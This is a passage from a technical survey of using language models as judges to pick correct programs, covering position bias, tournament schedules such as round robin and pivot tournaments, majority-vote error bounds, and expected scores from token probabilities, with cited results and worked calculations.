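The strength of the bias depends on the judge. In tests on text summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted how often a model chose the same position when a pair was shown in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position both times for 794 pairs and the first position both times for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed much less bias, with corresponding counts of 68 and 38.

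A judge's answers are partly random, so its verdict can change when two programs are swapped even if their order had no effect. When Zhao and colleagues showed judges pairs of generated programs twice in the same order, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B repeated its verdict only 58.6% of the time, and Qwen3-4B 83.6% of the time. A test that swaps the order should therefore also repeat the original order, so that randomness isn't counted as position bias.

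Reasoning before the verdict can make a judge much less sensitive to the order of the two candidates. Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in RewardBench's reasoning pairs and found that Qwen3-4B kept the same choice 76.4% of the time when it answered directly and 96.4% when it reasoned first.

### Order effects on code

*Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is an early study of pairwise judging in software engineering. Language models wrote three answers to each of 50 instructions in code translation, code generation and code summarisation. Two people scored the answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, including readability, without running tests. For each pair of answers, the judge could choose the first, the second or a draw. The human label was a draw if the answers' average scores differed by less than half a point. Random guessing would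 be right a third of the time.

The table gives the percentages for accuracy and what Wang and colleagues call "agreement" on the two tasks that produce code. G-Eval averages twenty verdicts per pair, and BatchEval judges several items together over five rounds. Auto-J, built on Llama 2, and Prometheus 2, built on Mixtral, are models trained to judge.

| Judge | Translation: accuracy | Translation: agreement | Generation: accuracy | Generation: agreement |
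|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 13.3 | 49.3 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o with G-Eval | 64.7 | 17.3 | 54.7 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o with BatchEval | 65.3 | 21.3 | 52.7 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 51.0 | 10.7 | 48.3 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 44.7 | 36.0 | 38.7 | 36.7 |
| Auto-J | 33.3 | 52.0 | 38.3 | 28.7 |
| Prometheus 2 | 33.7 | 35.3 | 37.7 | 31.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 36.0 | 78.7 | 34.7 | 72.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 29.0 | 48.7 | 32.0 | 40.0 |

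Wang and colleagues defined agreement as how often a judge gives the same judgment after the two answers swap order. They concluded that the best judges were highly inconsistent and recommended scoring answers individually.

However, the agreement figures can't be the share of pairs on which the judge reached the same outcome in both orders. Each task had 150 pairs, each judged in both orders, for a total of 300 verdicts. On translation, GPT-4o with BatchEval was right in 196 of them, so it must have been right in both orders on at least 46 pairs (196 − 150), or 31%. It reached the same outcome twice on those pairs, so its agreement would be at least 31%, but the reported figure is 21.3%.

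The measure may have counted how often a judge gave the same label, such as "first", in both orders. A low figure would then be a good sign for GPT-4o, and Llama 2's 78.7% would mean that it usually gave the same label whichever answer came first. Either way, the figures are not good evidence that the best judges were inconsistent.

The recommendation to score individually also lacks a direct test. For individual scoring, Wang and colleagues measured correlation with human scores, which for GPT-4o was 0.79 on translation and 0.57 on generation. These correlations are on a different scale from accuracy on a three-way choice, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better.

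In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) asked judges to predict which of two pieces of code a developer had preferred. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and required a choice each time. They report accuracy over all pairs, apparently counting inconsistent verdicts as wrong, and over only the pairs with consistent verdicts. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the approximate share of pairs with consistent verdicts.

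| Judge | Code completions | Requested edits | Chat answers with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 76% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 72% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 55% | 70% |

The prompts told the judges not to let the order influence them, but it still did. DeepSeek-R1's results show that even a reasoning model can be inconsistent. Consistent judges were also often wrong about what developers preferred, and on the pairs where GPT-5 was consistent, it matched the developer's choice between 53% and 63% of the time. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

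Zhao and colleagues used pairs from CodeJudgeBench to measure how the order of the two programs affects whether a judge chooses correctly. Jiang and colleagues, who created CodeJudgeBench, also examined order effects. The table shows how often two small judges chose the correct program, counting only the pairs on which they gave a verdict.

| Judge | Correct program first | Correct program second | Average |
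|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 67.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |

The two judges favored opposite positions. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the program shown first about 58% of the time, and its average accuracy was barely better than chance. Qwen3-4B favored the program shown second, mainly on hard pairs, where its accuracy was 39.9% with the correct program first and 52.1% with it second. On easy pairs, order made almost no difference, with accuracies of 91.2% and 91.8%. Position seems to matter most when the judge has little other basis for choosing.

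### Three ways to handle order

A system can handle position bias by counting a win only when the judge picks the same program in both orders, by choosing the order at random, or by averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders. To see how the agreement rule works, suppose a judge sees 100 pairs, each with one correct and one faulty program, and favours whichever comes first when it can't tell them apart.

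| Pairs | Choice when the correct program is first | Choice when the correct program is second | Result under the agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Correct | Correct | Correct program wins |
| 30 | Correct | Faulty | Tie |
| 10 | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty program wins |

This judge would appear 90% accurate if the correct program always came first, and 60% accurate if it always came second. The agreement rule turns the 30 pairs decided by position into ties. On the remaining 70, the judge is right 60 times, or 86%. A more biased judge produces more ties. If it were right in both orders on 40 pairs, wrong in both on 10, and decided the other 50 by position, half of all comparisons would end in a tie.

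The system still has to do something with the ties. If it breaks the 30 ties at random, it ends up with the correct program in 75 of the 100 pairs. Asking only once per pair, in a random order, also gives 75. This equality holds in general. Let a be the chance that the judge picks the correct program when it comes first, and b the chance when it comes second. With one call in random order, the chance of success is the average of a and b. With two calls and random tie-breaking, it is

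$$P(\text{right in both orders}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{right in exactly one}) = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

For a single pair, the second call makes the final choice more accurate only if the system acts on a tie, for example by asking a stronger judge or giving both programs equal credit.

Averaging over the two orders can recover more information than the agreement rule, but only if the judge gives graded answers, such as probabilities. If the judge only names a winner and its two verdicts conflict, each program has one win and the result is a tie, as under the agreement rule. With probabilities, the average can still favor one program. Suppose a judge gives the correct program a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and a 30% chance when it comes second. The verdicts conflict, but the average is 60%, so the correct program wins.

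This works well if the bias simply adds a fixed amount to the judge's preference. Let d be the judge's preference for program A, apart from any effect of order, and let β be the advantage of coming first. Both are in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that A is better divided by the probability that it isn't. The log-odds for A are then

$$\begin{aligned} d + \beta &\quad \text{when A comes first} \\ d - \beta &\quad \text{when A comes second} \end{aligned}$$

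The average of the two is d, so the bias cancels. Averaging the probabilities instead picks the same winner. But neither calculation corrects a mistaken preference, and the bias may not cancel if it changes depending on which program comes first. Averaging also requires the judge's probabilities or graded answers such as ratings.

Comparing every pair in a pool of sixteen programs takes 120 calls, or 240 if each pair is checked in both orders. Randomising the order instead takes only one call per pair, so the same number of calls covers twice as many pairs. Position can still decide an individual comparison, but no program benefits from always coming first, and the effect tends to even out when each program takes part in many comparisons.

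## Turning comparisons into one winner

A tournament needs a schedule that sets which pairs the judge compares and a scoring rule that turns the verdicts into one winner. The schedule largely determines how much compute the tournament uses. Both affect how much a wrong verdict hurts the final choice.

### Schedules and their costs

In a round robin, the judge compares every pair of programs once. Copeland scoring then gives each program one point per win and selects the program with the most points. A program's average win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win.

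How ties are scored can change which program wins. Sunkaraneni and colleagues use the agreement rule and give neither program a point for a tie. Suppose that, in a pool of eight programs, A has four wins and three losses, while B has three wins and four ties. A finishes ahead by four points to three if ties are worth nothing, but B finishes ahead by five to four if each tie is worth half a point.

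Other schedules use fewer comparisons:

- In single elimination, the loser of each comparison drops out. Each comparison removes one program, so a pool of N needs N − 1.
- A sequential champion meets the other programs one at a time, and whichever program wins each comparison stays on as champion. This also takes N − 1 comparisons.
- Swiss pairing keeps every program in the tournament and repeatedly matches programs with similar records. The designer chooses how many comparisons to make.
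- A pivot tournament compares every program with a few strong ones, called pivots.

The table counts one call per comparison, so judging each pair in both orders would double the figures. Comparisons in the same round can run in parallel.

| Schedule | Calls for 8 programs | Calls for 16 programs | Successive rounds for 16 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 28 | 120 | 1 |
| Single elimination | 7 | 15 | 4 |
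| Sequential champion | 7 | 15 | 15 |
| Swiss pairing with 3N comparisons | 24 | 48 | 6 |
| Three pivots | up to 26 | up to 58 | 2 |

The schedules that use the fewest comparisons are also the most vulnerable to judging errors. Suppose only one program is correct, and the judge prefers it to a faulty one 80% of the time. In single elimination, the correct program has to win every match, which happens 51% of the time with eight programs (0.8³) and 41% with sixteen (0.8⁴). With a sequential champion, its chance depends heavily on the order. In a pool of sixteen, it has an 80% chance if it enters last and needs one win, but only a 3.5% chance if it enters first and needs fifteen. Averaged over random orders, the chance is 42% with eight programs and 24% with sixteen.

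In a round robin, the correct program can lose a comparison and still finish first. With four programs, this gives no advantage over single elimination if verdicts between faulty programs are coin flips and the system breaks ties at random. Both methods then pick the correct program with probability p², where p is the judge's accuracy. In larger pools the round robin does better, because the correct program's expected lead grows with the number of opponents. *ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) simulated round robins between groups of programs and found that, with an accuracy of at least 90% and at least 25 incorrect groups, the correct group had the top score at least 89% of the time. In single elimination with 26 groups and 90% accuracy, the correct group would have a 59–66% chance of winning the four or five matches it needs.

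These calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent and that the pool has only one correct program. Single elimination does better when there are several, because a match between two correct programs always sends a correct one forward. The differences between tournament rules can be small in practice. On real software repairs, Sunkaraneni and colleagues found a gap of only 1.2 percentage points between the best and worst of four rules.

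The draw also matters in single elimination, because strong programs can knock each other out early. To reduce this risk, *SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first has a judge sort all the candidates into rough tiers, then spreads the strongest across the bracket. For eight candidates, this takes one sorting call and seven matches. When used to rank eight language models by their HumanEval programs, the method produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.93 with that of a full round robin. Scoring each program separately also took eight calls and reached 0.95. Both figures describe rankings of models over many tasks, where errors on single tasks average out, so they are weak evidence of how well either method chooses a correct program for one task.

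The same experiment shows that counting calls understates how much more computation comparison needs. The round robin made 3.5 times as many calls as separate scoring but used nearly eight times as many tokens (37.6 million against 4.9 million), partly because each prompt held two programs.

### V1-Infer: spending comparisons on close pairs

Singh and colleagues designed V1-Infer, a form of Swiss pairing, to get most of the benefit of a round robin from between N and 3N comparisons. The judge rates both programs in a pair from 1 to 10, and the size of the gap determines how much the result counts. If programs i and j receive ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, the weight of their comparison is

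$$w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9},\; 0.1\right)$$

The largest possible gap is 9, so the weight runs from 0.1 to 1. A one-point gap already has a weight of 0.11, so with whole-number ratings the floor of 0.1 applies only to ties. Each program's score is its weighted win rate,

$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

where the sums run over its opponents, and v is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

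Suppose a program wins one comparison by 9 to 3 and loses another by 5 to 6. The win has a weight of 6/9, or 0.667, and the loss has a weight of 1/9, or 0.111. The program's score is therefore

$$\mu = \frac{0.667 \times 1 + 0.111 \times 0}{0.667 + 0.111} \approx 0.86$$

An ordinary win rate would be 0.5. If the program then tied a third comparison, its score would fall to 0.82.

The algorithm chooses pairs in two phases:

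1. Every program starts with a score of 0.5.
2. In the coverage phase, the algorithm makes sure that every program meets at least two opponents. It starts with the programs that have met the fewest and pairs each with a new opponent whose current score is as close as possible. All scores are equal at first, so the first round is random.
3. In the refinement phase, the algorithm sorts the programs by score. Working down the list, it pairs each free program with whichever of the next eight has the closest score. If several are equally close, it prefers an opponent the program has not met.
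4. After each round, the algorithm updates the scores. When it has used all its comparisons, it returns the program with the highest score.

With sixteen programs, the coverage phase normally takes two rounds of eight comparisons. That uses up a budget of N comparisons before refinement starts, while a budget of 3N leaves four rounds for refinement. With eight programs, 3N is 24 comparisons, almost as many as the 28 in a round robin.

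Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparing a close pair gives the most information about the difference in strength between the two programs. That difference determines the probability p that one program wins, and the information from one comparison is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an even match but only 0.09 when one program has a 90% chance of winning, because the result is then easy to predict. However, comparing a close pair doesn't help select a correct program if both are correct.

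The scoring rule can overrate programs with narrow wins. A program that wins two comparisons by 6 to 5 gets a perfect score of 1, higher than the 0.86 in the example, because the weights only set the importance of a program's results relative to each other. The score also ignores the strength of the opponents, even though the refinement phase deliberately gives leading programs stronger ones. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the results would account for opponent strength.

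Singh and colleagues tested whether the choice of pairs matters by comparing V1-Infer with random pairing. On 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, using GPT-OSS-20B and 3N comparisons, V1-Infer solved 100 (76.3%) and random pairing solved 95 (72.5%). The theory predicts an advantage for V1-Infer, but a difference of five problems is too small to establish its size. V1-Infer also selected more accurately than pointwise scoring in their experiments. Because random pairing did nearly as well as V1-Infer, some of that gain may come from comparing programs in pairs rather than from choosing the pairs carefully.

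### A tournament around pivots

The probabilistic pivot tournament by Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, identifies likely winners early and compares everything else with them. It first arranges the N programs in a random circle, and the judge compares each one with its two neighbours. This takes N comparisons, and every program appears once in first position and once in second, which balances position bias. The k programs with the best average results become the pivots. The judge then compares the pivots with one another and with every other program, and the program with the best average over all its comparisons wins. The number of comparisons is at most

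$$N + k(N-k) + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

The three terms count the comparisons around the circle, those between pivots and other programs, and those among pivots. With sixteen programs and three pivots, the total is 16 + 39 + 3 = 58. The published algorithm skips pairs that were neighbours in the circle, so the true count is between 52 and 54.

Each comparison contributes a probability instead of a win or a loss. The judge rates both candidates on a 20-level scale, and the software averages the levels, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it, which almost rules out ties. It rescales these averages to between 0 and 1 and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to their difference. The difference is at most 1, so the resulting probability lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The formula is close to a straight line over this range, so the tournament in effect averages the rating gaps, and one comparison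 with a large gap cannot decide the result.

A correct program that does badly in the circle can still win, because it is later compared with every pivot. It is at some disadvantage, though, because most of its opponents are pivots, while each pivot is compared with the whole pool, including the weak programs. Dividing by the number of comparisons corrects for the number of opponents but not for their strength. Position bias can also return after the circle. The published pseudocode lists the pivot second in every pair with a non-pivot, so if the prompt used that order, a judge that favours the second position would favour the pivots. An implementation should randomise the order.

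Kwok and colleagues tested the method on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that software agents carry out in a command-line terminal, with 20 attempts per task. The judge read a record of each attempt, including the output of the agent's commands, so it had more evidence than a program's text alone.

| Method | Pairs compared in total | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | none | 52.64% |
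| V1-Infer, N comparisons | 1,400 | 64.64% |
| V1-Infer, 3N comparisons | 4,200 | 65.62% |
| V1-Infer, 7N comparisons | 9,800 | 65.53% |
| One pivot | 2,570 | 65.83% |
| Three pivots | 4,723 | 66.17% |
| Nine pivots | 9,630 | 67.13% |
| Round robin | 13,111 | 67.42% |

The first comparisons helped by far the most. V1-Infer with N comparisons achieved 81% of the round robin's gain over a single attempt with 11% as many comparisons. The pivot tournament did slightly better than V1-Infer for a similar number of comparisons, but a single task changes the score by 1.1 percentage points, and the best and worst tournaments differ by less than three points. The results are therefore stronger evidence for using a schedule with few comparisons than for choosing any particular one.

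### How repeated votes reduce errors

A system can also ask the judge about each pair several times and take a majority vote. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that, with enough votes, a judge only slightly better than chance can reliably select a correct program if its advantage holds on every relevant pair.

Their procedure first shows each of the N programs to a critic, a judge that accepts or rejects one program at a time, m times. It discards any program that the critic rejects even once. The judge then votes r times on each remaining pair, where r is odd, and Copeland scoring picks the winner. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

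- The pool contains at least one correct program.
- The critic never rejects a correct program, and each of its calls rejects a faulty one with probability at least β.
- In any pair with one correct and one faulty program, each vote favours the correct one with probability at least ½ + σ, where σ is the judge's edge (not the function σ(z) in the Bradley-Terry formula).
- Repeated calls about the same program or pair are independent.

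The proof starts with one correct program and one faulty one. The faulty program survives all m critic calls with probability at most (1 − β)^m. If it survives, the correct program can expect at least a ½ + σ share of the votes, so it loses the majority only if its actual share falls short of that by σ or more. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent results strays from its expected value, bounds the probability of this:

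$$P(\text{correct program loses the majority}) \le e^{-2r\sigma^2}$$

Both things have to happen for the faulty program to survive and avoid defeat by the correct one, so the probabilities multiply. The pool has fewer than N² pairs of this kind. The chance that something goes wrong in at least one of them is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, which gives

$$P(\text{selection error}) \le N^2 (1-\beta)^m e^{-2r\sigma^2}$$

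Copeland scoring picks a correct program if every correct program beats every faulty one. Suppose at least one correct program and U faulty ones remain. Each correct program then has at least U points. A faulty program loses to all the correct ones and can beat only the other faulty ones, so it has at most U − 1. The program with the most points must therefore be correct. This holds regardless of the verdicts between two correct programs or two faulty ones.

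The bound shows how the error falls as votes increase, but it greatly overstates how many votes a system needs. Take eight programs, no critic, and an edge of 0.1, which means the judge is right 60% of the time. To bring the bound below 5%, r must satisfy

$$64\, e^{-0.02r} < 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r > \frac{\ln 1280}{0.02} \approx 357.7$$

Each pair therefore needs 358 votes, rounded up to 359 because r must be odd. All 28 pairs would take about 10,000 judge calls. With an edge of 0.3, 41 votes per pair would be enough, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the edge. With an edge of 0.1, adding five critic calls that each catch a faulty program half the time reduces the requirement to 185 votes. This assumes that a critic never rejects a correct program. If each call does so with probability γ, the bound grows by mγ.

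The bound is loose for several reasons. It counts 64 pairs, although eight programs can form at most 16 correct-faulty pairs. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, and using 16 pairs with exact binomial probabilities would reduce the requirement to fewer than 200 votes. Even that is more than selection needs, because the proof requires every correct program to beat every faulty one, whereas a program can win a Copeland tournament despite several losses. Sunkaraneni and colleagues got most of the benefit from one vote per pair in their experiment on software repairs, and gained little from using more than three.

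### Votes that repeat the same mistake

Another, less encouraging explanation for the small gain from extra votes is that the judge may do worse than chance on some pairs. The theorem requires it to do better than chance on every pair of a correct and a faulty program, and an average accuracy of 60% doesn't guarantee that. Suppose each vote has an 80% chance of being right on 70 out of 100 pairs, but only a 20% chance on the other 30, where the judge misreads the task. A single vote is then right 62% of the time. With many votes, the majority is right on almost all of the 70 pairs and wrong on almost all of the 30, so accuracy levels off near 70%.

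The theorem's assumptions fail whether the pairs are taken together or one at a time. Across all the pairs, these errors are correlated, because one wrong vote on a pair makes the next vote on that pair more likely to be wrong. Within a single pair, the votes may still be independent, but on the 30 misread pairs each vote is more likely to go to the faulty program.

Kwok and colleagues observed this kind of limit. On pairs of Terminal-Bench attempts, their judge was right 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.5% with the average of sixteen. If its accuracy had been 74.7% on every pair and its votes independent, a majority of fifteen would have been right about 98% of the time. They attribute the diminishing gains to "correlated biases on harder examples". Judging by three separate criteria and averaging the scores helped slightly, giving 78.3%, compared with 75.2–76.4% for any one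 criterion.

Errors can also be correlated across pairs. If the judge wrongly flags a bug in a correct program, it may prefer nearly every opponent to that program, and a round robin then repeats the mistake instead of averaging it out. The bound by Sunkaraneni and colleagues still holds in this case, because adding up the chances of failure does not require the failures to be independent. The simulation by Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, however, assumes that pairs are independent, which they justify by noting that the model has no memory between calls. But separate calls use the same model and task description, so they can make the same mistake.

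### Circular preferences

*Who can we trust?* (2026) describes circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) as a pervasive problem when language models make comparisons. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that they are common even with GPT-4, and that earlier attempts to reduce them with six different prompts had little effect. Both papers discuss judging in general rather than judging whether code is correct.

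A cycle does no harm if all the programs in it are correct, or if all are faulty. If it contains both kinds, the judge must have preferred a faulty program to a correct one at some point, but the cycle alone isn't enough to tell where. Suppose only A is correct, so the judge's mistake is preferring C to A. Suppose also that a fourth program, D, loses to all three.

Under Copeland scoring, A, B and C each have two points, so a random tie-break picks A a third of the time. In single elimination, whichever of the three meets D in the first round wins the tournament. If A meets D, for example, B knocks out C and then loses to A. A random draw therefore also gives A a one-in-three chance. With a sequential champion, the last of A, B and C to enter always wins, because it beats whichever of the other two won their match.

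The effect of a mistake on V1-Infer depends on the ratings and on which pairs are compared. If the judge wrongly prefers C to A by one point but prefers A to B by six, A's large win outweighs its narrow loss. If A and C are never compared, the mistake can't affect the results. In a pivot tournament, a mistake matters more when it involves a pivot, because a program that is not a pivot has few other results to balance it. If A is the only pivot, C's win over A makes up a large part of C's record.

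Fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives each program a single strength, so the final ranking cannot be circular. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) fitted one to the results of a round robin among 20 chat models. The ranking had a correlation of 85.4% with one based on human votes when the fit used the judge's graded preferences, and 84.4% when it used only wins and losses. But the fit does not show which verdict in a cycle was wrong. In the four-program example, A, B and C have identical records, so they would receive equal strengths.

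### ExPairT-LLM compares outputs, not programs

ExPairT-LLM also uses a Copeland tournament, but it runs the candidate programs and has the judge compare their outputs. In the experiments by Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, each task usually had 25 candidates and five test inputs written by GPT-4o. The system ran every program on the inputs and grouped programs that gave the same outputs. The judge, OpenAI's o1-mini, then saw the task, the inputs and the outputs of two groups, and chose the more suitable outputs. The group with the most wins went forward.

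In the paper's example, the programs are meant to return the length of a string. On the input "Banana", one group of programs returns 6, another 5 and another 4, and the judge should choose 6. That group contains a correct program and one that always returns 6. To separate them, the system asks the judge whether two programs in the winning group are equivalent and, if not, to supply an input on which they differ. The judge suggests "Apple", and the system runs both programs to confirm that their outputs differ. It then splits the group and holds another tournament, in which the judge should prefer 5 to 6. The process ends when the judge finds no further input on which the programs give different outputs when run.

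Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen chose this design because they thought comparing programs directly was still too difficult for language models. A judge that compares outputs doesn't have to trace the code, though it still has to work out which output the task requires. In comparisons involving a correct group, the judge chose that group's outputs 87% of the time for programs by CodeLlama and 96% of the time for programs by DeepSeek-Coder.

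Grouping also makes the tournament much smaller. A round robin among 25 programs takes 300 comparisons, but ExPairT-LLM averaged 16.1 comparisons of outputs and 9.6 questions about equivalence on HumanEval. It selected a correct program on 89–94% of tasks, depending on which of five models wrote the candidates, while a single program from the same models was correct on 38–65%. These figures exclude tasks where all or none of the candidates were correct, so an oracle would score 100%. Recovery was 76–90%.

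The judge contributed much of this gain. When the system took the largest group instead of holding a tournament, its success rate fell by 24.6 percentage points on average. Removing the equivalence questions lowered it by 7.7 points. The method does not suit programs that give no explicit output or behave randomly, and it needs a safe way to run every candidate.

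## Formats that combine scoring and comparison

Some formats fall between pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison. A judge can see two programs together and score each separately, or it can compare them on one criterion at a time. Software can also replace the judge's stated score with an average over all the scores it might have given.

### Two programs, two scores

In joint rating, the judge reads both programs in one prompt and scores each of them. *DnA-Eval* (2024) called this format "pairwise scoring" and argued for it because a judge that sees both candidates can pick up subtle differences, and because scores are easier to interpret than a bare preference. Ratings of 9 and 3 mean a clear win, ratings of 6 and 5 mean a close call, and ratings of 2 and 1 suggest that both programs are faulty. V1-Infer weights its comparisons by the size of the gap between the two ratings.

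When a judge rates two programs in the same prompt, each rating depends on the other program. A program rated 8 beside a faulty one might get 6 beside a better one. Ratings from different prompts therefore lack a common scale, which makes a minimum score harder to set than with pointwise scoring.

Joint rating shows the judge both programs without forcing a choice, so it also helps to explain why comparison often works better. In *MENLO* (2025), judges graded responses in 47 languages on a five-point rubric, seeing either one response or two, and could give equal grades in both cases. Seeing two raised their accuracy at predicting the preferred response by up to 18 points. The responses were not code, but the result shows that seeing a second candidate can help even without a forced choice.

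*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared all three formats on RewardBench. The table shows accuracy on the benchmark's mathematics and code pairs when the judges answered without first writing an explanation. Each format took two calls per pair, one for each answer when answers were scored separately and one for each order when both were shown together.

| Judge | Separate scores | Joint rating | Preference only |
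|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 92.4% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.9% | 87.6% | 64.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.5% | 80.2% | 50.6% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 77.6% | 75.1% | 44.1% |

The strongest judge did slightly better when it only had to name a winner than when it rated both answers together, while the small judges did far worse. Having the small judges explain briefly before the verdict raised their preference accuracy to between 64% and 78%, still below their accuracy with joint ratings. The study suggests that writing a score for each answer serves as an intermediate reasoning step. All four models are old, but a developer who uses a small judge to save compute may face the same problem.

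Joint rating does not remove position bias, because one program still comes first. *J1* (2025) trained judges to reason before answering, some on pairs and some on single responses. The judges that scored responses separately did better when a verdict counted only if it was right in both orders.

### Expected scores from token probabilities

The usual method keeps only the judge's most likely score. The alternative is to use the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, like the earlier average for a five-step preference scale. Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to the possible scores for two programs.

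| Score | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Expected score | 4.50 | 3.85 |

The most likely score is 5 for both programs, so they tie. Their expected scores differ because the judge gives B a one-in-five chance of deserving the lowest mark. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that two programs can have the same most likely score but different expected scores. It does not prove that the program with the higher expected score is better, which experiments would have to test.

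For a yes-or-no judge, the probability of "yes" can be used in the same way. As *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out, a single sampled verdict keeps only one bit of this information and produces many ties.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that the expected score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases, across four judges, two sets of preference data and several formats. Ties explain most of the difference. When the judges scored answers separately from 1 to 9, the most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. On those pairs, the expected score picked the better answer 72% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. That advantage on tied pairs should raise overall accuracy by 3.7 points for GPT-4o and 6.7 for Llama, and the actual gains were 4.0 and 7.1 points.

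Using a finer scale did not work as well as using the probabilities. With 99 levels instead of nine, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs. Llama's tied less often, but still on 24% of pairs.

Expected scores were less useful when the judge wrote an explanation first, because it then put nearly all its probability on one score. Leaving out the explanation raised pointwise accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 points with expected scores and 1.4 points with the most likely score. However, the explanations were short, and the models weren't trained to reason at length. Qwen3-4B, which was, became much more accurate on RewardBench's mathematics and code pairs when it reasoned first, so the result is a poor reason to turn off reasoning in newer judges.

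### LLM-as-a-Verifier

Kwok and colleagues combined joint rating with expected scores in LLM-as-a-Verifier, the system behind the pivot tournament for agent runs. One prompt holds the task, one criterion and two runs. The judge analyses both runs, then scores each from 1 (incorrect) to 20 (correct). It writes the scores as letters so that the software can read a probability for each level. The score of a run τ is

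$$\text{score}(\tau) = \frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,\,k} E_{ck}(\tau), \qquad E_{ck}(\tau) = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \phi_g\, P_{ck}(g)$$

where G is the number of score levels, φ_g is the numerical value of level g, and P_ck(g) is the probability the judge gives that level on criterion c in evaluation k. E is the expected score, and the final score averages it over C criteria and K repeated evaluations. Only one run appears in the formula, but the prompt contains two, so a run's score can still change with its opponent.

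The formula gives a developer three ways to spend more compute or extract more information:

- **Finer scales.** Accuracy on pairs of Terminal-Bench runs rose from 73.1% with G = 1 to 77.5% with G = 20. A scale with one level could not separate any runs, so G = 1 presumably means reading only the most likely score.
- **Repetition.** Like repeated votes, averaging several evaluations reduces randomness but not consistent mistakes.
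- **Separate criteria.** The judge considers in turn whether the run meets all the requirements, whether the final output has the expected form, and whether the logs show signs of failure.

Kwok and colleagues attribute the benefit of finer scales to a better signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average gap between the scores of correct and incorrect runs, divided by the standard deviation of that gap. But the ratio rose only from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, that would raise accuracy from 78.1% to just 78.8%. Most of the improvement more likely came from fewer ties.

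### How much of the gain is tie-breaking

Whole-number scores from the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, tied on 26.7% of Terminal-Bench comparisons. Averaging sixteen evaluations reduced this to 5.5%. Expected scores never tied, even with a single evaluation.

Kwok and colleagues illustrate the difference with two runs in which an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. The successful run waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs directly. The failed run gave up on the original query twice, then got its reference output from a copy of the database with added indexes, so it never checked the new query under the right conditions. The judge usually noticed this flaw but described it as minor. The table shows the judge's scores over 100 evaluations of this pair, with ties broken by a coin flip in the last column.

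| Score | Correct run higher | Tie | Incorrect run higher | Right after coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 | 56 |
| Expected, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69 |
| Expected, 1 to 20 | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77 |

The rise from 12 to 69 overstates the improvement, because a selector has to break ties, and doing so at random would raise the first row to 56 on average. The other 13 successes come from information in the probabilities. If the expected score kept the 12 clear wins, it was right in 57 of the 88 tied evaluations (65%), close to the rates on RewardBench. The further rise from 69 to 77 is small enough to be due to chance.

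The whole-number scores also never favoured the wrong run, and averaged over all 100 evaluations, they would have selected the correct run, as would the expected scores. Expected scores help most when a system can run only one or a few evaluations of each pair.

The broader results fit this reading. Kwok and colleagues count a comparison as correct only if the correct run scores strictly higher, so every tie counts as a failure. They report that one evaluation with expected scores was 74.7% accurate, matching the average of sixteen whole-number scores. If coin flips settled the 5.5% of comparisons that still tied, the whole-number scores would reach about 77.5%, the same as sixteen evaluations with expected scores. Expected scores save compute, but their advantage in accuracy mostly disappears with enough repetition.

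The method doesn't work directly with some of the strongest models, because their providers don't reveal token probabilities. Kwok and colleagues therefore passed GPT-5.5's written analysis to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which supplied the probabilities.

| Evaluations per pair | GPT-5.5's own scores | Ties | Its scores with coin flips | Expected scores from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 10.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
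| 16 | 79.1% | 5.0% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

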